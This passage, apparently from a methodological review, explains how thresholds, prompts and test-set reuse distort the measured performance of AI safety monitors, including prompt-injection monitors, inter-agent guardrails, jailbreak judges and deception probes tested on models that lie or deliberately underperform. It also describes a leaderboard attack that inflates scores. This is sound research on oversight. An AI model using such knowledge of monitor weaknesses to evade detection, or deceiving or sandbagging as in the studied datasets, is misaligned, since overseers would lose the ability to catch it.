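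The remedy is to calibrate on whole tasks. The builder sets the threshold using the highest score from each harmless calibration task, so 59 independent tasks are enough for a 5% limit on false alarms per task. A builder who assumed independent steps could instead limit false alarms to 0.51% per step, which would take 585 harmless steps. That is about as much data as 59 ten-step tasks, but the task-level method doesn't require the steps within a task to be independent.

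Calibrating on maxima raises the threshold, which can reduce detections. Gao measured this on AgentDojo, a test environment where an agent uses tools while an attacker hides instructions in the tools' output. The agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any attempt in which the agent ignored the attacker, and as a detection if it flagged any attempt in which the agent obeyed.

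When Gao counted only the first attempt, a monitor that used the visible text caught 5 of 14 harmful cases at its 5% threshold. When Gao counted all ten attempts and recalculated the threshold, the monitor caught 2 of 38 harmful cases. The two sets of cases differ and the first is tiny, but a detection rate measured on single attempts may not hold for a system that retries.

### How thresholds travel

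For the main AgentDojo comparison, Gao calibrated on 100 harmless cases, more than enough for either limit. The threshold meant to allow at most 10% false alarms flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate that high would have been about 0.2%. The test set used different tasks, and the scores for harmless cases had evidently shifted. The probe caught 20 of 38 harmful cases at the 10% threshold. At the 5% threshold, it caught two and raised no false alarms.

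A second probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, best distinguished harmful attempts from harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.92. At its 5% threshold, however, it caught none of the 38 harmful cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the AUROC is measured on single attempts and the detection rate on cases. The sample also fell just short of the 40 harmful cases Gao had set in advance as a minimum. Still, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate extends only to about 9%, so the probe would be of little use at that threshold.

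Choosing a probe by AUROC can therefore favor one that detects less at the chosen threshold. In an exploratory analysis on a dataset about predicting refusals, Gao retrained a probe to rank well at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate at the 10% threshold rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. Retraining for the 5% threshold instead lowered detection there from 71.9% to 57.4%.

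Thresholds sometimes produce close to the false positive rate they were set for. On the refusal dataset, the original probe's 10% threshold flagged 8.7% of harmless cases. On a dataset of high-stakes conversations, it flagged 2.0% of harmless cases. The 5% threshold flagged 1.0% on that dataset and caught only half of the high-stakes inputs, which is about what one would expect from a calibration set of 69 cases.

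Xiao's guardrail raised more false alarms on new replies than on those used to set its thresholds. The guardrail is meant to catch hidden instructions that spread from one agent to the next, and it does this by measuring how much an agent's reply overlaps with the records the agent has read. Xiao set a separate threshold for each of two language models, using 192 legitimate replies from each and allowing at most three false alarms. The chosen thresholds produced none. Xiao then tested them on 192 more legitimate replies per model, written in response to new request templates and with differently formatted records. The guardrail flagged 7.8% of the replies from GPT-6 Luna and 35.9% of those from GPT-6.1 Sol.

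In an earlier experiment, where calibration and test replies shared their templates, the calibrated threshold produced no false alarms in the test. Testing on a random split of one collection would therefore have missed the threshold's failure on new templates. The calibration set also had less variety than its size suggests, because its 192 replies came from only 24 templates. The exact rates are a poor guide to ordinary email, since half of the legitimate tasks required quoting or reusing a text, which the guardrail mistakes for an attack.

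Raising the threshold did not solve the problem either. Nineteen of GPT-6 Luna's replies passed on an instruction that the next two agents carried out. At a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail caught 11 of these replies but also flagged 36.5% of legitimate ones, and at the higher, calibrated threshold it caught one of the 19.

Fomin tested each prompt-attack probe on a dataset left out of its training, and the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Part of this range arises because F1 depends on how common attacks are. In one of the two datasets where 0.01 was best, 95% of the prompts were malicious, so flagging nearly everything scored well. False positive rates do not depend on how common attacks are, but they also varied. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the probes flagged 0.4% of the prompts in a set of everyday questions and instructions and 17.4% of those in a set of business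 emails. Reporting results at the best threshold for each dataset would hide this variation.

### What a few target labels add

Deployers who can label some target examples can use them to set the threshold. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps with Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text by giving probabilities. On 31 benchmarks, they asked it to detect failures such as sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks.

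| Threshold | Target labels used to set it | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | None | 0.706 |
| Fitted on a few examples | 10 | 0.793 |
| Cross-validated | Half the benchmark at a time | 0.822 |
| Oracle | The whole benchmark, including the scored examples | 0.849 |

Setting the threshold with ten labeled examples closed about three fifths of the gap in median F1 between the default threshold and the oracle, and using twenty barely improved it further, to 0.797. A paper that reported only the oracle figure would overstate the median F1 by 0.143 for deployers who keep the default and by 0.056 for those who label ten examples.

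The labels helped because Jev ranked cases well but its probabilities were inaccurate. On a typical benchmark, its average probability differed from the actual share of failures by about 0.125. The largest gains came on four benchmarks where Jev gave failures low scores. Ten labels raised the median F1 on those benchmarks from 0.535 to 0.829.

On eight benchmarks with more carefully checked labels, the default threshold was about as good as a cross-validated one, and fitting on ten examples typically lowered performance by 0.025. Guo and colleagues still recommend fitting on ten. A more cautious deployer could first compare the monitor's average score with the share of labelled examples that are harmful, and keep the default unless the two clearly differ, although ten labels are only enough to detect a large error.

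The result also depends on how common the failures were. They made up about 40% of a typical benchmark, so ten random examples would usually include several. Ten random conversations from traffic where one in 10,000 is harmful would almost certainly include none. Ten labels are also far too few to guarantee a low false positive rate, since guaranteeing even a 10% limit on that rate requires 29 harmless cases.

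### What harmless or unlabelled target data can repair

A deployer can reset a quantile threshold using only harmless examples from the target setting, which are much easier to collect than harmful ones. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one benchmark to detect unsafe combinations of a photograph and a request, then applied them to another. They used two models and four layers, and tested transfer in both directions. Thresholds set for 5% false positives on the source benchmark gave false-positive rates of 1.7% to 13.6% on the target benchmark in one direction and 55.0% to 79.5% in the other.

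Zhang and colleagues then reset each threshold at the 95th percentile of the harmless target scores. This brought all 16 false positive rates to between 4.2% and 5.1%. Rates near 5% were guaranteed because they were measured on the same examples used to set the thresholds. A deployer would need a separate harmless sample to check the new threshold.

Averaged over layers, the probes detected only 6.4% to 14.4% of harmful cases, while flagging 5% of cases at random would catch 5%. An oracle threshold, chosen using all the target labels, raised the detection rate only to between 6.9% and 14.8%. It helped little because the probes no longer reliably ranked harmful cases above harmless ones (AUROC 0.48 to 0.67), and moving a threshold does not change the ranking.

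Probes trained on the target benchmark caught between 34.4% and 88.9% at the same limit. The top of that range is inflated because many test photographs also appeared in the training data. When the training and test photographs were kept separate, these probes caught between 29.9% and 41.3%, still far more than the transferred probes.

A deployer with only harmless target data also cannot tell whether the harmful scores rose along with the harmless ones. In the example with normal distributions, resetting the threshold to 2.445 restores the 5% false positive rate either way, but the monitor then catches 80% of harmful conversations if the harmful scores rose too and 52% if they did not. Telling these cases apart requires harmful examples from the target.

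When harmful conversations are rare, the deployer can set the threshold using unlabelled traffic instead of a sample of harmless conversations. If a share a of all traffic triggers an alarm and a share π is harmful, the false positive rate cannot exceed a/(1 − π). With a = 1% and one harmful conversation in 10,000, the upper limit is 1.0001%. The method fails when harm is common. If 40% of conversations are harmful and the monitor flags 5% of all conversations, it misses at least seven eighths of the harmful ones. If the deployer keeps updating the threshold, a wave of attacks would also raise it and let more attacks through.

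Statistical corrections that estimate the share of harmful cases from unlabelled scores are less dependable. Guo and colleagues tried one that adjusts every probability to match the estimated share. Its median F1 was 0.571 or 0.690, depending on the starting assumption, below the 0.706 they got with unadjusted scores and a threshold of 0.5.

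## Choosing the prompt

A prompt can be any text, so it gives builders more options than a threshold, which is a single number. Builders have to choose a prompt for a judge model and, for many deception probes, the honest and deceptive instructions used in training. They use those instructions only in training, but the instructions determine which difference between the activations the probe learns.

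A search over the layers of a 32-layer model has at most 32 candidates, but a search over prompts has no such limit. A builder may reword an instruction thirty times in an afternoon, checking the score each time, and save only the last version. Without a record of how many prompts the builder tried, nobody can calculate how much picking the best one is expected to inflate the score.

### How much a judge's wording matters

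In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with twelve prompts that all defined harm in the same way. The judge rated six models' answers to 400 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Half the prompts had the judge assess each claim in an answer separately, and half had it give one overall verdict. Half of each group also gave the judge the role of a safety expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

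The judge rated between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful, depending on the prompt. Changing only the prompt's wording shifted this share by up to 20.1 points. Most of the sensitivity came from requests for copyrighted text, where the harmful share varied by 39.6 points across the twelve prompts. It varied by 3.5 points for cybercrime, 4.3 for chemical and biological requests, and no more than 5.4 in any other category. A judge that looks for cyberattacks may therefore be much less sensitive to the wording of its prompt than the overall figures suggest. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment measures how much the ratings vary between prompts but not which prompt's ratings are correct.

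Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, did have labels and could measure false alarms. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts are written to look dangerous, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of the 100 harmless prompts under the standard instructions. Rewording the instructions lowered the rate to 49%, and keeping the original wording but swapping the letters A and B, which stood for "flag" and "do not flag", lowered it to 33%. The model missed at most 3% of the harmful prompts under each version.

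A builder who tried all three versions on XSTest and reported the last would appear to have removed two thirds of the false alarms. But the same swap raised the false positive rate of another model, OLMo-2-7B, from 3% to 73% on a benchmark of moral judgements. Rewording barely affects other judges. Gemma-2-9B's false positive rate on XSTest went from 34% to 35%, and Kramár and colleagues found no significant improvement from eight alternative prompts.

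The best wording may also depend on how the judged text is written. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) lists prompt sensitivity among the problems that evaluations of safety judges usually overlook. In its tests, small changes, such as a different style of model output, raised the share of harmful cases a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset.

### Prompts chosen with uncounted labels

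Researchers met this problem earlier in few-shot learning, where a language model learns a task from a handful of examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that published methods often used many more labels than the advertised handful, because their developers had picked the prompts on large validation sets. One example is CLIP, a model that classifies images without any examples of the task. Its released code showed that its developers had tuned its prompts on the 1.28 million labelled training images of ImageNet, the benchmark on which they reported its accuracy. The developers attributed a 5% gain to prompt tuning.

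Perez and colleagues measured how well a builder could choose a prompt without those extra labels. They asked nine language models about 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace, with an average of 12 candidate prompts for each kind. They chose a prompt by cross-validation on just five labelled examples, and used held-out labels to identify the best one. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average one only about 56% of the time. Using up to 40 examples did not clearly help.

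Some of the 5 to 7 points must be luck. Perez and colleagues estimated each prompt's accuracy on 120 test examples per kind of fact, so each estimate has a standard error of up to 4.6 points, and the highest of 12 such estimates will usually be too high. This does not affect the weak results of cross-validation, because they come from a comparison with an average prompt, which involves no search over test scores.

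Ten labels were enough to improve the threshold of the commercial judge Jev, but 40 were too few to reliably identify a good prompt. Jev's threshold was far off on some benchmarks, and a large error can be detected with a few labels. Good prompts often differ by only a few points, which is much less than the noise in a score based on 40 examples.

Perez and colleagues recommend that researchers report every prompt they considered and count any labels used to choose among them as part of the method's data. By that standard, a builder who compares twenty prompts for a "zero-shot" judge on 500 labelled conversations has tuned the judge on 500 labels.

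### Fifty-seven pairs of instructions

Natarajan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate the 57 pairs of instructions they compared for their deception probes. Twenty-three pairs follow a 1991 taxonomy of deception. Sixteen of these target kinds of deception such as bluffing, concealment and overt lies, and seven are controls that target non-deceptive behaviour such as joking. The other 34 pairs express the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different ways. One of the simplest pairs is "Always tell the truth" and "Always tell lies".

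The probes were trained on activations from Gemma 2 9B, leaving out the last five tokens of every factual statement. In a sentence such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal", the probe therefore learns from activations recorded before the sentence becomes true or false, and has to rely on the effect of the instruction. The probes were tested on ten datasets of the model's own answers. In some, the model is under pressure to lie for an employer, and in others it deliberately underperforms on a test.

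In the preliminary sweep of 2,000 probes, the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the training facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. A repeat on Llama 3.3 70B gave 71.0% for the instructions and 5.8% for the layer.

These shares depend on how widely each setting varied. Natarajan and colleagues tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma's 42, all in the middle or later part of the model. Including the earliest layers would probably have given the choice of layer a larger share. The instructions, by contrast, ranged from orders to lie to requests for mild exaggeration. The result is good evidence that the wording of the training instructions matters a great deal, but it does not show that the choice of layer can be ignored, especially since target labels changed the measured loss by 0.065 in the medical study.

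### What the choice for each dataset adds

After the sweep, Natarajan and colleagues fixed the layer, the tokens and the training facts, and compared three ways of choosing the instructions.

| Instructions | Target labels used to choose them | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default pair from earlier work | None | 0.689 | – |
| One pair for all ten datasets | 150 examples from three datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
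| Best taxonomy pair for each dataset | All the test labels | 0.797 | 0.108 |

For the last row, the paper says, "we simply run all probes and report the best-performing one". Using a separate pair for each dataset instead of one pair for all adds 0.797 − 0.721 = 0.076, which is 70% of the total gain of 0.108. Without labels from each dataset, or some other way to know which pair suits it, a deployer can expect at most the remaining 30% of that gain.

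The 70% is approximate because the last two rows also differ in their candidate pairs. Natarajan and colleagues say the pair behind the 0.721 was chosen without the taxonomy, whereas the 0.797 comes from taxonomy pairs. If one taxonomy pair had averaged, say, 0.75 across all ten datasets, then 0.029 of the 0.076 gain would come from better instructions in general, and only 0.047 from choosing instructions separately for each dataset. The score of the best single taxonomy pair would show the actual split, but the paper gives only the score of the best pair for each dataset.

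Even the 0.721 depends partly on labels from the target datasets. Natarajan and colleagues chose that pair using 50 examples from each of three datasets (AI Liar, Convincing Game and Instructed Deception). They did not test on those examples, so the score is not inflated by a chance fit to them. But the average of ten datasets includes these three, on which the pair had an advantage it would not have on an unfamiliar dataset. An average over the other seven would be a fairer estimate for a deployer without labels.

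AI Liar is also small. If the 50 examples came from its 54, only two honest and two deceptive answers were left for the test. An AUROC based on the four possible honest-deceptive pairs can hardly distinguish one probe from another, yet it would make up a tenth of the average.

One dataset also accounts for a large share of the gain. On MASK known facts, where the model is under pressure to contradict something it knows, the default probe scored 0.374, and a probe trained on instructions about giving convenient answers scored 0.697. This improvement of 0.323 accounts for 0.032 of the average gain of 0.108. Much of it comes from correcting the sign, since reversing the default probe's scores would have produced 0.626 without any new instructions, although that too would have required target labels.

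Natarajan and colleagues label the 0.108 gain as an oracle result in their abstract, but in their summary for general readers they leave this out and say they improved detection accuracy by 20% on average. That figure appears to be the average of the ten relative gains in AUROC. MASK known facts, with a gain of 86%, contributes almost nine points to that average. The rise from 0.689 to 0.797 is a relative gain of 16%.

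A deployer with labels for each dataset could do much better by training a probe on them than by choosing among prompts. For each dataset, Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The 0.797 therefore applies to an unusual deployer, who knows which pair of instructions works best on the target dataset but cannot train on the labels normally needed to find that out.

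### Luck and knowledge in the oracle score

Luck could account for a noticeable part of the 0.797. MASK known facts has about 125 deceptive and 84 honest examples. If 16 independent probes all had a true AUROC of 0.70 on a dataset of that size, the best would score about 0.06 above its true value on average. The real excess must be smaller because the probes are not independent. The scores of six of the 16 taxonomy probes had an average correlation of 0.85, so those six act more like one or two candidates.

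Natarajan and colleagues tested how much luck affected the ranking of the 16 probes. Ten times per dataset, they split the data in half at random, picked the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first on the second half in 45% of cases and in the top three in 67%. If only luck separated the probes, these figures would be 6.25% and 18.75%. Much of the ranking is therefore stable within each dataset.

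The stability of the probe rankings varied widely between datasets. On Instructed Deception, the same probe won on both halves in all ten repetitions. On a MASK dataset in which the model has to repeat and defend its lies, the probes' rankings on the two halves were only weakly correlated (0.20). Yet the best taxonomy probe beat the default by 0.162 on that dataset, one of the largest gains, and luck of about 0.06 can't explain all of that gain. Several taxonomy probes may have been similarly good and all better than the default, in which case choosing among them hardly mattered.

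Natarajan and colleagues report how the chosen probe ranked on the second half but not its average AUROC there. Comparing that average with the best probe's score on the same data would show how much of the oracle gain is luck. The test also cannot show what a deployer without labels would achieve, since the first half supplies target labels. A stable winner confirms that the labels contain useful knowledge, but a deployer without them would need to get that knowledge from another source.

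### Knowing the type of deception in advance

Natarajan and colleagues propose basing the choice of prompt on a threat model. An organisation that mainly fears concealment would train its probe on instructions about concealment, without looking at any target scores. To test this, they generated a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 types of behaviour by prompting the model to engage in that behaviour or avoid it. These prompts used different wording from the training instructions. They then tested every probe on every dataset.

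The matched probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases. If the two were equally good and the cases independent, 12 or more wins would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The matched probe also ranked in the top three in eight cases, compared with an average of three if the 16 taxonomy probes were ranked at random. A name chosen in advance therefore gives some information about which probe will work.

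The 12 wins out of 16 overstate the evidence that matching helps, because a probe can beat the default either by suiting the type of deception or because taxonomy probes are better in general. On the datasets for evasion, hoaxes and forgery, the matched probes scored between 0.989 and 0.999, but many of the unmatched probes also did well. In eight of the 16 cases, the matched probe was not in the top three, and in four it did not beat the default. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the probes partly detect a shared intention to deceive. Comparing each matched probe with the average of the 15 unmatched ones would separate the effect of matching from any general advantage of taxonomy probes.

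The results also don't support a specific figure such as 0.797, because that number comes from real benchmarks, while the wins and ranks come from synthetic data in which an instruction names the behaviour, much as in training. Natarajan and colleagues write in the abstract that the synthetic experiments "suggest" the ceiling is achievable in advance, which is the most the experiments can support, but in a figure caption they write that the experiments "confirm" it.

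A more direct test would use the ten original datasets. Someone who has not seen the scores would read each dataset's description and record which of the 16 types fits it best. The average AUROC of the chosen probes would then estimate what a well-informed deployer could achieve. The best probe looks easy to guess for some datasets, such as MASK known facts, which is about pressure and where the probe about lying under pressure did best. It is harder to guess for deliberate underperformance, where the concealment probe did best but a reasonable person might have picked pretence or partial truth before seeing the results.

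### Moving a prompt to another benchmark

In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) ran a cleaner version of the procedure for image judges. They wrote 15 versions of a prompt that asks whether an input is safe or unsafe and tested them on seven models. The score was the probability a model assigned to "unsafe" as its first token. The standard deviation of this score across prompts for the same image averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark.

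The researchers made all their choices using 8,109 labelled training examples from one benchmark, UnsafeBench. For each model, they tried every combination of the 15 prompts with four ways of handling the probabilities, one of which left them unadjusted. They also built a monitor that averages the scores from all 15 prompts and then adjusts the result. For every monitor, they set the threshold that caught the most unsafe training examples without flagging more than 5% of the safe ones. They then fixed these choices and measured false positives on UnsafeBench's test split and on a different benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench.

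| Monitor | False positives, UnsafeBench test | False positives, HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, adjusted | 5.1% | 19.5% |
| Average of 15 prompts, adjusted | 6.0% | 17.4% |
| One prompt chosen for detection, unadjusted | 5.9% | 16.2% |
| Average of 15 prompts, unadjusted | 6.0% | 17.4% |

With so many training examples, luck had little effect, and the false positive rate on the test split was close to the intended 5%. From that result alone, an evaluator would have concluded that the monitors were well calibrated. But on HoliSafe-Bench, they raised three to four times as many false alarms as planned. These figures are averages over seven models. When Weng and colleagues chose the prompt by the quality of its probabilities and left the scores unadjusted, individual models' false positive rates on HoliSafe-Bench ranged from 0.4% to 52.1%. The task also changed somewhat between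 the benchmarks, since the monitors judged an image alone on UnsafeBench and an image together with a user's question on HoliSafe-Bench. A deployer may well face a change of that size.

Moving to a different benchmark also reversed which monitor was better. Weng and colleagues compared the adjusted monitors by log loss, which measures how accurate probabilities are and penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Lower is better. The single prompt had been chosen on labelled examples like those in UnsafeBench, and on that benchmark it beat the average of 15 prompts for all seven models, with a mean loss of 0.546 against 0.566. On HoliSafe-Bench, the average did better for six of the seven models, at 0.651 against 0.680.

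Even with plenty of labels, a builder can choose a bad prompt by optimising the wrong measure. For two of the models, the unadjusted prompts with the lowest log loss on the training data had AUROCs of 0.432 and 0.366 on the same data, which is worse than guessing, while the median prompt scored above 0.75. The chosen prompts made more mistakes than the others, but they had lower log loss because they made those mistakes with less confidence. A builder who needs a monitor to rank cases well, or to detect many positives at a low false positive rate, should choose the prompt by that measure.

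Deployers who have no labels can average the outputs of several prompts. The unadjusted average of all 15 prompts had a lower log loss than the best single prompt on 13 of the 14 pairs of model and benchmark, even though Weng and colleagues used the test labels to find that best prompt. Averaging mostly improved the probabilities, not the ranking of cases. On a typical pair, the average had a higher AUROC than about 8 or 9 of the 15 prompts. Averaging also protects against the worst prompts, some of which had an AUROC below 0.5. It takes 15 queries per input instead of one, but averaging only three prompts typically achieved 60% of the improvement in log loss.

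## What happens when one test set is used again and again

A builder who compares 15 prompts on a test set usually uses the scores to write a sixteenth, then uses that result to decide to try a different layer. A year later, another group starts from the published configuration and tests its own improvements on the same examples. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, meaning that each new analysis of a dataset depends on the results of earlier ones.

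Reusing a test set can bias results even if every researcher follows good practice. Suppose one paper reports that middle layers do best on a deception dataset. A second paper therefore searches only the middle layers, and a third combines the second paper's probe with a prompt that also did well on that dataset. Even if the third group fixes its configuration before scoring it once, the score is not an unbiased estimate, because the dataset's labels shaped the configuration through the two earlier papers. Safety researchers do share test sets. Bajwa and Poesio tested their deception probes on AI Liar, which has only 54 examples, and so did Natarajan and colleagues.

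### Fixed questions and adaptive ones

A question here means a request for an average over the test set, such as a monitor's accuracy or detection rate. If a builder fixes a list of k monitors before looking at the n test examples, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any measured accuracy is wrong by more than ε:

P(any error > ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

The number of monitors that a test set can reliably measure grows exponentially with the size of the set. A builder who wants to be 95% sure that every measured accuracy is within five percentage points of the true accuracy can test up to 550 monitors on 2,000 examples, about 82,000 on 3,000 and about 12 million on 4,000.

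The inequality no longer applies if earlier test scores influenced the choice of monitors. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no model at all, only an online leaderboard that scores lists of yes-or-no labels:

1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. Submit a new list that takes the majority vote of the kept lists on each example.

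Each kept list agrees with the true labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With k random lists and n test examples, the vote's expected accuracy is roughly Φ(√(k/πn)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 400 lists and 400 examples, the vote scores about 71%, while the best single list would score about 57%. On new examples, both are right half the time.

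Combining several high-scoring sets of predictions can therefore inflate the test score far more than picking the best one, and it takes only one adaptive step. A builder who averages the judges that did well on the test set is following the same procedure as someone who combines random labels, but starting with better predictions.

In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues worked out how many questions an analyst can answer accurately from a dataset under different rules.

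| Questions | Answers | Number that n examples can support |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Exact | Exponential in n |
| Adaptive | Exact | About n |
| Adaptive | With random noise added | About n² |
| Adaptive, in r rounds | From a method that detects overfitting | Exponential in n/r |
| Adaptive | From a very slow algorithm | Nearly exponential in n |

Adding noise helps because exact answers reveal too much about individual examples. The algorithm in the last row is impractical because its running time grows exponentially with the number of features per example. Two other papers, by Hardt and Ullman and by Steinke and Ullman, proved that under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive questions. The proofs assume an adversary who knows the true distribution and tries to cause errors, so they limit what anyone can guarantee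 but don't predict what will happen in ordinary research.

### A test set that can be reused

In a second paper, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a practical algorithm called Thresholdout. The builder may do anything with the training data but can question the holdout, a test set whose contents stay hidden, only through the algorithm. Someone first sets a tolerance, a noise level and a budget. For each question, the algorithm then does the following:

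1. If no budget remains, refuse to answer.
2. Calculate the answer on the training data and on the holdout.
3. Add random noise to the tolerance and check whether the two answers differ by more than the result.
4. If they do not, return the training answer and leave the budget alone.
5. If they do, return the holdout answer with random noise added, subtract one from the budget and redraw part of the tolerance's noise.

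Suppose the tolerance is 0.04 and a probe is right on 90% of the training data and 89% of the holdout. The algorithm will almost certainly return 90%, so the builder learns only that the two figures are close. If the probe is instead right on 80% of the holdout, the builder gets a figure near 80% and loses one unit of budget.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, a standard from data protection under which replacing any one holdout example would barely change the probability of any answer. A configuration based on such answers cannot depend much on particular examples, so it cannot overfit them. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with n, as long as the training and holdout answers disagree fewer than about n² times.

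Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem and the remedy on random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 features drawn from a normal distribution. They assigned the labels by coin toss, so no classifier could do better than 50% accuracy on new examples.

The simulated analyst used a procedure that looks careful, keeping a feature only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in the training data and the holdout and was at least one standard error from zero in each. About 500 of 10,000 useless features (5%) pass this test by chance. The analyst then built a classifier that combined the selected features by vote. With 500 features, it scored over 63% on both the training data and the holdout, averaged over 100 repetitions. Its accuracy on fresh data was 50%, although the agreement between the first two scores would have reassured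 most readers.

When the analyst had to check correlations through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy. In a second experiment, where 20 of the features were weakly related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation would not have solved the problem if the analyst had used the same data to select features and evaluate the final classifier.

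A builder of deception probes could easily repeat the analyst's mistake. A model's activations include thousands of numbers per token, and the builder might keep those that "replicate" on the test set, thinking this is good practice.

However, the formal guarantee requires a huge holdout. Suppose a builder wants to ask 1,000 adaptive questions, allows for ten disagreements, and wants 95% confidence that every answer is within five points of the truth. The theorem then requires about 69 million examples. For 1,000 questions fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2,100. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings than the proof needs, and these worked on the random data. A safety researcher with 300 examples could do the same, but would have no proof that the answers were accurate.

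### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose a simpler rule for competitions, such as Kaggle's, where participants submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The rule, called the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by more than a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. It rounds the scores it reveals to the nearest multiple of the margin.

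With a margin of 0.05, a participant can improve their score at most about 20 times, however many submissions they make. They learn only that their other submissions were not clearly better. The attack with random labels then fails because the attacker can't tell which of the losing lists were slightly better than chance.

Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They simulated the attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels. Ordinary scoring made the final submission look much better than chance, while the Ladder's error was no larger than expected from picking the best of many random lists. On 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's system.

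The worst-case error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so it is still large for small datasets. For 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence, Blum and Hardt's bound is about 0.16 with 10,000 labels and 0.45 with 500. They also prove that no rule could make the worst-case error shrink faster than with the square root of the number of labels.

Using several accounts weakens the protection, because each one receives its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Twenty research groups using the same safety dataset amount to at least twenty accounts.

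Thresholdout and the Ladder also need someone to keep the test labels secret, because anyone who can download them can calculate exact scores as often as they like. Either mechanism could protect a public safety dataset only if an organisation kept a second part of it private and scored submissions on that part.

Even a perfectly protected test set only predicts performance on data from the same distribution. These mechanisms limit how much luck inflates a score, but they don't address inflation from knowledge of the target data.

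### Why the famous test sets survived

Two studies from 2019 found that repeated use had done little damage to the standard test sets of machine learning. Thousands of researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same examples for years, with exact scores and no limit on the number of evaluations. According to the theory above, this should have made the test sets useless long ago.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and scored published classifiers on them. The new CIFAR-10 set, CIFAR-10.1, is the one Fregonara and colleagues later used. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower than on the original test set for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. The classifiers that led on the old images led by even more on the new ones. If overuse of the old test sets had caused the drop, the most recent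 classifiers should have lost the most, since their designers had learned from all the earlier results. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptive overfitting was not responsible.

Kaggle competitions allow a more direct comparison, because Kaggle scores every final submission on a second, previously unused test set. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues cited discussions among participants and wrote that such comparisons frequently revealed significant overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues later compared rankings on the reused and fresh test sets systematically in more than a hundred competitions, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*). In the photo-quality competition that Blum and Hardt studied, the leading submissions did slightly worse on the reused set than on the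 fresh one, apparently because the reused set happened to contain more hard examples.

Several explanations fit these results, and they apply to safety datasets to different degrees.

A large test set leaves little sampling error for repeated tuning to exploit. ImageNet's standard test set has 50,000 images, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 0.2 points. On a safety dataset with 200 examples, the standard error at the same accuracy is 2.8 points, so size offers no such protection for datasets of a few hundred examples.

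Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether a new method clearly beats the previous best are effectively following the Ladder, even without a rule. Safety papers often reveal more by publishing scores for every layer, prompt and dataset, which lets later researchers combine whatever did well. A margin large enough to be safe on 200 examples would hide most of the improvements that papers report.

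The best submissions in the photo-quality competition made mostly the same mistakes, so their errors gave little basis for choosing among them. Such similarity should also partly protect safety datasets from the inflated scores that reuse can cause. For example, Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes had highly correlated scores. The protection is weaker when researchers compare probes, guards and prompted judges, which work in different ways.

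Image classifiers improved by tens of points over the years, so chance contributed little to the differences between old and new ones. But when a deception probe beats its predecessor by two points on 54 examples, the difference could be due to chance.

Kaggle hides the test labels, restricts how often participants can submit, and decides the winner on fresh data, which removes much of the reward for overfitting the leaderboard. A labelled dataset that anyone can download has none of these safeguards.

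One reason for optimism is that most safety datasets are only a few years old, and researchers have tested far fewer methods on them than on ImageNet. To get direct evidence, someone could repeat Recht and colleagues' experiment by collecting a new version of AI Liar with the original procedure and rescoring the published probes on it. If the most recent probes' scores fell the most, reuse would be the likely cause.

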